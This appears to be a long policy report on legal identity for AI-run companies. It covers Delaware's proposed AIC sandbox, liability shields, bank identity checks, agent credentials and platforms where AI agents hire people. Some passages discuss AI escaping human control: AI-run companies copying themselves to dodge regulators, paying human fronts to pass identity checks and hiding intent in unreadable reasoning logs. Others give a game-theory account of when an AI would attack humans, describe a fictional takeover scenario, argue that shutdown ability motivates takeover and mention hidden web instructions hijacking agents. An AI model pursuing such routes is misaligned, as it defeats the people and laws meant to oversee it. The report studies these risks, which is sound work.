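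Delaware calls the new entity an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. By December 2025 the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a group to work out a structure for testing AI in corporate governance, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported. She announced the plan in July 2026 with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme that Norm Ai is building.

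*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create AICs but allow them only within a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox.

### The AI manager and the human

Under the draft, an AIC's manager must be an AI agent, meaning software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The company may conduct any lawful business except banking, as long as it keeps to a statement of purpose filed with the state. The proposal's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company."

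The company has exactly one owner, called the member. The draft divides the work between them as follows.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Running the business from day to day | The AI manager |
| Recording each of the manager's actions in a signed record | The AI manager |
| Paying out profits to the owner | The AI manager or the owner may decide |
| Choosing and replacing the AI manager | The owner |
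| Signing documents filed with the state | The owner, or an agent acting for it |
| Starting a lawsuit in the company's name | The owner only |

The provision in the second row removes the need for a human signature. Signing a record requires an intent to authenticate it, but the draft presumes that an AI agent intends whatever it does. The agent's signature on a contract could also bind the company. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, that would depend on the authority the company's governing documents gave the agent and on what the company had told the other party.

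The Delaware proposal would even require an AIC to have an AI agent as its manager. If an AIC loses its manager, the owner runs the business temporarily but must appoint another AI agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve a company that goes without an AI manager for longer than that.

Sandbox applicants must be companies or other organisations, so no individual can own an AIC directly during the trial. The owner must therefore appoint a living human being as its "member representative" to act for it. The application must also name a human point of contact, and the draft does not prevent one person from filling both roles.

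The public certificate that creates the company names only the owner and the registered agent, not the representative. The agent is a local firm that accepts legal papers and keeps the representative's contact details. The representative accepts the authority of Delaware's courts by taking the role, but the draft does not require this person to supervise the AI, understand the business or approve any decision. The duties of loyalty and care fall on the owner, which is an organisation. A British nominee director has stricter legal duties than the representative, though he may ignore them in practice.

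The owner signs state filings under penalty of perjury. An agent may sign for the owner, and the draft does not require the agent to be human.

### Capital and liability

The draft relies mainly on financial requirements rather than on a responsible human. An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum. Insurance is optional.

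This matters because an owner would usually be safe from claims over what the AI does. If the company had adequate capital at the time of an act, nobody could hold the owner responsible for it merely because the company was the owner's instrument or agent. The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

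Suppose an AIC has $1 million, which is adequate for its business, and then causes $10 million of damage. The victim can claim the $1 million, but can recover the rest from the owner only if one of those exceptions applies.

Creditors may have another way to recover money from the owner. The draft also requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this could make the owner cover the whole $10 million. But a different clause protects owners from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two clauses to decide how far the owner is protected.

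If the shield holds, how much victims can recover will depend largely on the minimum capital that the Secretary of State chooses. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that damages against an AI person would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. Delaware's capital rule is a sensible response, but a small minimum would do little for victims of a large accident.

### A two-year trial with confidential records

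A committee would choose which companies could take part. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, and people with experience in law or AI. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, and each test would have to finish within 24 months.

Participants could deal only with other organisations during the test, because the draft's definition of a permitted counterparty excludes individuals. An AI-run shop like Andon Market in San Francisco therefore could not sell to ordinary shoppers as an AIC. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC would have to give its owner's name and registration number and explain the liability shield. The company's name would have to include "AIC" or the words it stands for.

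The committee could also exempt a participant from other state rules, including licensing requirements, but only if the agency in charge agreed. The draft could therefore be used to lift other signatory requirements as well as the rule about human directors.

The applicant would have to swear that it could switch off the AI agent. The Secretary of State or her nominee would run the trial, and could suspend it immediately and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, a crime or harm to the state's residents. Appeals would go to the committee that the Secretary chairs. The draft rules out judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law.

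Regulators could inspect a participant's records, but the public could not use Delaware's freedom of information law to see what the state received. The committee would have to publish a final report after the last test, but interim reports would be optional. These limits are hard to reconcile with a promise by Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI Commission, who told its quarterly meeting that the sandbox would have "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. Some secrecy is reasonable for commercial plans, but the draft extends it to complaints and the results of investigations, which outsiders would need to judge the trial.

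None of these proposals is law. On 19 November 2026 Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in Delaware's General Assembly, and the sponsor's line on the June draft is blank. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax and a fee, and it would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in the US Congress, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His request does not stop the state from legislating.

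### Argentina's plan and the bans on AI personhood

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called in June 2026 for "non-human corporations" run completely by AI agents, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*. But the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter (the person who sets up the company), according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*.

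Argentina's proposal would give the promoter unlimited liability, which makes it much harsher on the human than Delaware's. Someone with a house and savings would be more reluctant to promote a company they could not control than someone with no assets, so the rule might push the job towards people who could not pay a large claim.

Some American states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the country's first such law in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the two laws prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from treating AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. At least four states now have such a ban, according to Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026).

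Bans on AI legal personhood probably do little to stop AI from running a company, because the company is the legal person. Utah's ban, for example, is narrow enough that the state has let a chatbot renew prescriptions.

### The case for AI companies in the open

In 2023, Nay argued in *Science* that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge, as he and Patibanda-Sanchez recall. If he is right, rejecting the AIC would not keep humans in charge of companies, because AI agents would run ordinary LLCs without telling anyone.

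The two supporters wrote in Fortune (2026) that a ban on this is unlikely to work. They would rather give an AI system a recognisable legal identity, so that victims have something to sue and the authorities can trace its conduct. They note that people also contested the modern corporation when it was new.

An openly AI-run company could be easier to supervise than one that uses a nominee. A regulator investigating an AIC would know from its name that software ran it, would have a record of every decision and could order the owner to switch it off. With a company like one of Phil Crowshaw's, the regulator would instead find a nominee on Sark who knew nothing about the business.

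The draft doesn't require a business run by AI to become an AIC. A business that already lets AI run its LLC could carry on, and a fraudster could still hire a front for about £500. An AIC would have to submit to a committee, lock up capital, report to the state and pay $1,000 a year in tax. In return, its owner would get legal certainty and protection from claims over the AI's acts. Careful firms might accept these terms, so Delaware could learn something from the trial about how honest AI-run companies fail. It would learn very little about the companies that most need supervising unless legislators also penalised people who conceal that software is in charge.

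*How to Count AIs* proposes a stricter version called an "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and the company could act only by using that certificate, so every action could be traced to them. Delaware's draft would allow actions to be traced only as far as another company, and the registered agent would hold the representative's name privately.

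### Nobody to imprison

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre want to stop these companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, before the companies spread. Hoel is a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Their working paper is dated November 2026, and Hoel publicised it on 2 December in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026).

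Over the centuries, companies have acquired many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel worries that an AI system running a company could use all of these rights without any legislature having decided that it should.

An M-corp that breaks the law would also escape the most serious punishment. The worst it faces is a fine or dissolution, according to Markovic (2026), who describes the paper in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Hoel and Aguirre think such companies look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery".

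Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $1 million, with a one in ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company that cares only about money would go ahead. A human manager with a one in ten chance of going to prison might well refuse. If the company owns only $200,000, its expected loss falls to $20,000, and raising the fine makes no difference.

People also deter each other in milder ways. *Human Indignity* (2018) points out that colleagues, friends and relatives can put pressure on whoever controls a company, while software has no such ties.

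The threat of prison is uncertain for human-run companies too. American prosecutors declined to charge Aventis over the Ketek study, although the doctor who invented patients for it went to prison. With an M-corp, there is usually a person who started the software or receives the profits, and prosecutors can charge that person if they can prove involvement. Hoel and Aguirre's argument is strongest when the person started the system long ago and had no idea what it would do.

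They also raise a problem of proof. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, but the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in reasoning logs that could run to billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Delaware's draft addresses part of this well by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A claimant would therefore not have to find evidence of knowledge or intent in the logs. But the presumption applies to the AI agent and its company, so it does not give prosecutors a human to charge.

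### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre describe thousands of M-corps that are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. The Marshall Islands already permits companies governed through software. When regulators pursue one M-corp, the group goes to court, moves the assets it can reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker controls many false identities on a computer network.

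People who own shell companies already move money between them routinely. AI could reduce the labour involved, because each new company needs forms, correspondence and bookkeeping, and an AI system could do that work for thousands of companies at once.

This would be hard to do in Delaware's sandbox, because each new project needs a separate application, the committee can refuse, and one AIC may not own another. However, the draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee could catch this during the trial, but a permanent law without a committee would have to prohibit it.

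The Marshall Islands scenario doesn't depend on Delaware. Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. They suggest that stronger FATF standards could cut M-corps off from banks. But reminding company formation agents of the FATF rule had no clear effect in the experiment, which is a reason for caution.

### The person paid to be in control

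The pair's main demand is that every company operating in a country have a known person behind it who has real control and answers for its actions. They also want a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Developers would have to keep AI reasoning readable, and those who built opaque agents would bear more of the liability.

This requirement is stronger than what most company law now imposes. Britain's identity checks establish that a director exists, but Hoel and Aguirre want to know that somebody is in charge. Their requirement would clearly rule out an AIC whose human only receives letters.

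But they admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. That is a serious gap, because nominees like Crowshaw and Lu Zhang have long done the same for ordinary companies. An M-corp that paid someone to do this would look like any other company on the register.

The law could make "real control" harder to fake than a name. It could require the human to have the power to stop the AI and block payments, and it could limit how many companies one person may answer for. Inspectors could also visit unannounced and ask about recent decisions, such as why the company bought a warehouse. Someone who had never looked at the business would struggle to answer. These measures would raise the price of a front well above £500 and make bulk fronting like Crowshaw's almost impossible.

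They would work less well on a person who has full power but never uses it. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the responsible person as liable for an agent's acts but absent when it acts, and argues that even one fast agent is already more than that person can supervise. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario of how this might end, in which AI systems run companies and need human employees only because the law requires them. The staff become a "physically embodied rubber stamp" for the AI's instructions. This happens because companies with meaningfully involved human leaders are less productive and lose out to competitors, without anyone being bribed or hiding.

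*From Slaves to Synths?* warns that human wrongdoers could also hide behind "synthetic fronts", with engineers building autonomy into a system and then disclaiming control. California has partly dealt with this by barring people who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm on its own. Delaware's liability shield instead makes it easier to avoid responsibility, at least for owners who keep their companies well funded.

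### Rights as a safety measure

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that giving AI some legal rights could make humans safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that they mean economic rights like those of a company, which would let an AI system make contracts, own property and go to court.

Their reasoning comes from game theory. An advanced AI system with goals unlike ours might expect humans to shut it down, and humans might expect it to seize power. Each side then has a reason to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. If the system could keep what it earned and enforce its contracts, both sides would profit from continuing to trade, and an attack would end those profits.

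Whether that would work depends partly on how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to the AI system, and each year counts for 95% as much as the one before. All its future trade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. If a successful attack is worth 100 units and a failed one nothing, an attack with a 10% chance of success is worth only 10 units, so the system should keep trading. At a 50% chance, the attack is worth 50 units, more than all the future trade.

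Economic rights would therefore offer the most protection against systems that are useful trading partners but would probably lose a fight, and much less against one that expects to win. The argument also depends on the system believing that humans will respect its rights, which is hard to guarantee when a legislature can repeal them.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI system ownership of the computing resources it needs and of its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It argues that a superintelligent system's main reason to take over is our ability to turn it off. But that ability also lets us correct mistakes. Hoel objects that rights are by nature a freedom from control, and that AI systems can copy themselves, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

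Delaware's AIC would not test Salib and Goldstein's idea, because the AI manager could make deals but would have no stake of its own in keeping the peace. The company could own property, but its profits would belong to the human-made organisation above it, and the state could have the manager switched off.

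## Accounts: the customer behind an AI agent

An AI-run company in Delaware would in practice need a bank account for the cash the draft requires it to hold. Banks run their own identity checks, often called "know your customer" checks, on both individuals and companies.

### What a bank must establish

The rule in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a US bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. A US customer gives a taxpayer number, while a foreigner can give a passport number instead. The bank must then verify enough of this information to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is.

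The bank can verify a customer's identity by checking a passport or driving licence, or by comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records. The customer does not have to visit a branch. The bank may complete verification a reasonable time after the account opens, so a customer may use the account, on terms the bank sets, before their identity is confirmed. The bank's procedures must cover when to refuse or close an account if the check fails.

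Software cannot be the customer, because FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, generally defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account". Companies and trusts count as persons, but a computer program doesn't, and it has no date of birth or taxpayer number to give. For some groups that are not legal persons, such as civic clubs, the customer is the individual who opens the account, according to the rule's definition on BankersOnline. The definition does not mention software, but a bank that took the same approach would treat the human who opened an account for an AI system as its customer.

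A company can be a customer even if software makes all its decisions. The bank can verify the company's identity from documents such as its articles of incorporation, and the identification rule requires the bank to look into the people who control the account only if other methods fail. A separate Treasury rule generally requires a company to name its main owners and one individual with significant control over it. That individual could be a paid front, which is also possible with identity checks on directors.

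But fronting for a bank account is riskier than fronting for a company, because the bank sees the payments. FinCEN stresses that checking identity is only one of a bank's duties, which also include reporting suspicious activity. Someone with no apparent business who suddenly receives large sums from strangers may have to explain them.

### Cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a named holder. On networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, it uses a private key (a large secret number) and an address calculated from that key. Anyone can send money to the address, and whoever has the key can spend it. The network accepts a payment if its digital signature matches the key. Producing the signature is a calculation, so an AI agent can do it just as a human can. The signature identifies the key rather than the person using it.

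Identity checks return when someone converts the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In the United States and other countries that follow the FATF's standards, exchanges that trade it for dollars must identify their customers. An AI system could avoid an exchange by paying suppliers who accept cryptocurrency, but most landlords, shops and tax offices do not. It could also pay a front with a verified exchange account to convert the cryptocurrency.

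The authorities still have some control over money in wallets. Many networks publish every payment, so investigators can follow money from one wallet to another. Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue the main ones can freeze the tokens at a particular address. They don't need to know whether a human or an AI system has the key.

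### Agents that use their owners' accounts

Most consumer AI agents don't need a wallet or bank account of their own, because they work through accounts their users already have. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

A dot in ChatGPT keeps working between chats. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It then checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

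The dot may have to sign in to the shop's website to do this. The user can connect a password manager and approve a saved login, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The password manager 1Password can log an agent in without showing it the password (Hale, *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, 2026). This makes the password harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what the agent does once it is signed in.

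*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a method such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that when ChatGPT first connected to bank accounts in May 2026, it could read balances and transactions but could not move money.

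| What the user does | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|
| Links a bank account to ChatGPT (May 2026) | Read balances and transactions, but not move money |
| Approves a saved login | Use the website until the session ends |
| Approves a purchase with a fingerprint | Complete that one purchase |

The bank or shop therefore identifies the customer once, and the agent can act many times in that customer's name. The fingerprint check on each purchase is the main exception, but it is OpenAI's own design, and the company expects users to delegate more over time. The check could also become a formality, because a user who has approved 50 sensible grocery orders may not read the next one carefully.

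### What the account holder is bound by

An account holder who never saw an order may still have to pay for it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without human review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters were thinking mostly of automated ordering systems, but in their commentary they also anticipated AI that could act autonomously. They treated the program as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the result.

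Suppose a user tells an agent to buy headphones for under $150 and it orders a $400 pair. The user cannot get out of the contract just because no human reviewed the order. They could argue that the agent had no authority to spend that much, a question section 14 leaves to ordinary contract law. A court might still side with the shop, which had no way of knowing about the limit.

The Act also lets people cancel certain mistakes, such as ordering 100 copies of a book instead of 10 from a website that gives them no chance to correct the number. But this rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program, so it would not obviously cover an error by the buyer's own agent.

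Card protections may help some of these buyers. OpenAI says its wallet preserves the usual protections for eligible disputes, though banks have raised concerns about fraud claims when an agent uses a customer's card, according to Global News. The bank has a stronger case if the customer approved the purchase with a fingerprint.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with harm rather than contracts. It stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it or that someone else was partly to blame. If an agent published a false accusation from a user's account, the user could not avoid liability just by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but the person accused would still have to prove their case.

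Neither law requires a human to approve anything in advance. Both give the account holder a reason to supervise the agent, but that works poorly if the account holder approved a login two weeks ago and doesn't know what the agent is doing today. A stranger may also cause the trouble by hiding instructions in a web page to hijack the agent. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI's protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. The bank and the shop would then know who owned the account, but not who wrote the instructions.

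### When the platform objects

A user may let an agent act in their account even though the company that runs the website objects. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a California law, both of which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

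An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had willingly shared their login details, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney took a similar view of Comet and granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon would probably win because the user's permission did not amount to permission from Amazon, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

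The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that when a user gives Comet a task on Amazon's website, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On that reasoning, Perplexity had not accessed the computers, so it could not have accessed them without authorisation.

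Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal decided only whether Amazon deserved an injunction while the case continued. The panel sent the dispute back to the lower court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), where Amazon could still try to prove its claims.

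For now, the user's permission is probably enough under the anti-hacking law, at least in the western states and for a product that works like Comet, a browser that people install on their own devices. The answer may be different for other agents. A dot, for example, uses a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers, so a court might decide that OpenAI is accessing the website, which would bring the case closer to *Power Ventures*.

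The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve customers who use agents. A platform can prohibit agents in its terms of service, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may increasingly rely on such terms. Some retailers already ban agents, according to Steele. A platform could also close the account of a customer who ignores the ban. An agent buying headphones can try another shop, so a ban confines it much more when the platform has no close substitute.

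### A market in borrowed identities

Platforms can at least see that something is using a customer's account. Protecting an account or a job is harder when a real person has agreed to help someone else pass the check.

North Korean IT workers used Americans' identities to get remote jobs, and Christina Chapman hosted the employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme defrauded 309 US businesses and two international ones, involved 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

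In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit about $284,600 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850, the amount that Fortune (2025) reported she had charged for her help. Her fee was about 1% of the scheme's revenue, or roughly $570 for each of the 311 businesses. The amount per business is close to the £500 that people reportedly charge to front a British company, although Chapman did much more work and took a much greater risk.

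Some of the workers' wages went into Chapman's own bank accounts. A bank could have identified her correctly and still not have known who had earned the money. It would have had a better chance of noticing if it had asked why so many employers were paying one person.

In April 2026 two men from New Jersey received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for a similar scheme that placed workers at more than 100 US companies and raised more than $5 million for North Korea. They and four other American helpers shared nearly $700,000. Eight other defendants were still at large, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

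These penalties are far more serious than a three-year ban on being a director, yet people took the work. The two cases can't show how many others refused it for fear of prison, or how many helpers the authorities never found. The workers in both cases were human, but an AI system with money could look for the same kind of help.

### Tying agents to verified people

Several proposals would make it easier to trace an agent's actions to a person. The simplest is to give agents identifiers, as in the national register that Hoel and Aguirre want. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as one running copy of an assistant. Someone dealing with that copy could use its identifier to look up information, such as its safety certifications, and to report a problem.

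A delegated credential also records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The design in South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. A website would receive verifiable information about the user, the agent and the permission the user has given it. For example, a user could let an agent book flights for up to $500 without letting it change the account's address. The user could later cancel this permission without closing the account.

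Payment companies are already doing something similar. Visa says its system with OpenAI replaces card details with tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases". Users can set spending caps, approval thresholds and restrictions on merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. A spending cap can limit an agent even when its user isn't monitoring it. If the network declines every payment above $150, the agent cannot use its token to buy $400 headphones. But the cap covers only that token, so an agent that can use another card or a cryptocurrency wallet may be able to avoid it.

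A valid credential would show that somebody with a verified account had authorised a particular agent within certain limits, but not that this person understood the task, was supervising the agent or was acting on their own behalf. Chapman could have authorised hundreds of agents under her real name, though a website might detect this or cap how many agents one person may authorise. The credential would also remain valid if hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to misuse its powers.

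Agents without credentials would be harder to deal with. An agent that signs in with its user's password can look much like the user, and someone who wants to hide an agent has no reason to declare it. Websites could respond by demanding proof of identity from everyone, including people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. But people like Chapman could still pass that check and then hand over the account.

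## AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and pay them to do what software cannot do alone. The tasks it has advertised include collecting parcels, checking on events in person and signing documents, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

Signing for a parcel is harmless, but an AI agent could in principle also use a platform like this to hire someone to sign as a company's director or open a bank account. How much that matters depends on how often AI agents actually hire people there, which the early publicity did not reliably show.

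### How the hiring works

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built RentAHuman in a day and a half and launched it with a co-founder, Patricia Tani, on 1 February, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate. Once a developer connects an AI agent to the site, the agent can message a worker directly or advertise a task, called a bounty. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, often a photograph that records the time or place, and the agent accepts it.

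Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* gives an example of hiring by an AI agent working as intended. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

### Many workers and little work

People signed up quickly for RentAHuman. The site had about 518,000 workers by mid-February, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, and 776,000 by July, by the platform's count in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

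A profile doesn't show that someone is working, or even able to work. JURIST's commentator, an Iranian lawyer, registered mostly out of curiosity and learned from the site while registering that bounties were not available in his country.

Becher compared 590,000 workers with 11,300 active bounties in March, or about 50 people for each job. The real shortage of work was probably much worse, because the site seems to have counted every place in a listing as a separate job. One listing can hire many people. For example, a listing that paid $1 for following a social media account might have 500 places. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found only 303. These offered exactly 12,049 places in total, the same as the number of bounties shown on the home page. The site had 539,000 registered workers at the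 time, or nearly 1,800 for each listing.

The number of people who completed a job is less clear. Tani put the total at about 5,500 by March. In the February data, workers had filled fewer than 3% of the places, but those records are unreliable because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker. Futurism's *Meat Space* describes a $40 offer to collect a parcel in San Francisco. The offer attracted 30 applicants, but two days later nobody had collected the parcel.

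Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some advertisers take the work without paying. One of the pair followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid. They think the practice is widespread, but one attempt and some patchy records are weak evidence for that.

### The people behind the agents

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He later accepted a job putting up flyers, but the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups.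 Becher adds that, in Rogers's experience, human founders closely directed some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

The site's data also suggest that people were doing much of the hiring. Of the 303 listings in February, 204 came through the web page, which is designed for human users, and 99 came through connections designed for software. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for someone writing each one by hand.

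Neither figure measures how many tasks an AI agent chose for itself, because a person can use a script to post listings through a software connection, and an agent can use a web page. Workers have even less information, because the site labelled the advertiser as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software.

The business has since moved further towards human customers. *RentAHuman*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists data collection for AI and robotics companies among the service's current uses, and recordings of household chores for training robots among the tasks it has handled. The service's home page now invites people to post tasks themselves. An AI agent can still match workers to tasks, but in many cases it may do little more than book workers for a company that has already decided what it wants.

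### Listings that raised security concerns

Mehta and Deshkumar examined how many of the 303 listings could help someone commit fraud or another abuse. Two coders independently read every listing and decided whether it was relevant to security. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, they treated the listing as harmless. They then sorted the relevant listings into six categories, with a kappa of 0.81.

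| What the listing sought | Number of listings |
|---|---|
| Information about a place, organisation or person | 12 |
| New accounts, often in bulk | 8 |
| Artificial activity on social media | 5 |
| Registrations through referral links | 5 |
| Someone to stand in for another person's professional identity | 4 |
| Help with a login code | 1 |

The categories add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total, but the study counts 51 abusive listings, or 17%, when it tests some screening rules. It does not explain the difference.

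Some of these listings may have been innocent. One offered money for meeting a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Several others came from an automated system that paid workers to phone organisations, such as a public library to confirm its opening hours. The coders included such tasks because the same method could be used in a harmful plan, so the totals cover possible as well as actual misuse. A listing for a worker to find and approach a named person in San Francisco was more worrying.

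The four identity listings come closest to a market for people who act as fronts. The most explicit was for a native English speaker to present someone else's professional profile in job interviews and daily conversations with the team. It paid $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours ($1,800) and required "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A related listing from the same advertiser received 72 applications.

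Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that the platform was moderating its listings. They wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings, only one of them harmless. This suggests that a platform could catch the crudest offers with little effort. However, they wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once advertisers learned which words to avoid.

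### What workers had to reveal

A worker may have to give up some privacy even when the task is legitimate. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined what listings required workers to submit, disclose or do to let the advertiser check the work.

The sample came from searches on 31 May 2026, which returned 980 listings from RentAHuman and one from a rival, Human Pages. A third site, GoHireHumans, had no jobs. After YeckehZaare removed promotions, offers of services and entries that required no human action, 779 tasks remained. Advertisers had already cancelled 404 of them.

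Two coders independently checked each listing for 13 possible requirements, without seeing the results of an automated keyword search. A third coder resolved their disagreements. Of the tasks, 48.5% involved doing something in the physical world, 37.1% required photographs, 30.9% required proof of identity and 24.4% required the use of an external account.

Proof of identity here means anything that identifies the individual worker. An honest advertiser may want it to check that the right person did the job, so the 30.9% does not measure attempts to borrow identities. The coders did not record whether a requirement was proof of completion, a condition for getting the job, or the job itself.

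YeckehZaare combined the requirements into a score from 0 to 5, and 56.2% of the tasks scored 4 or 5. Requiring proof of identity is enough to give a listing at least 4 points, so the high scores partly reflect YeckehZaare's judgement about which requirements are most serious. No workers had a chance to confirm that judgement.

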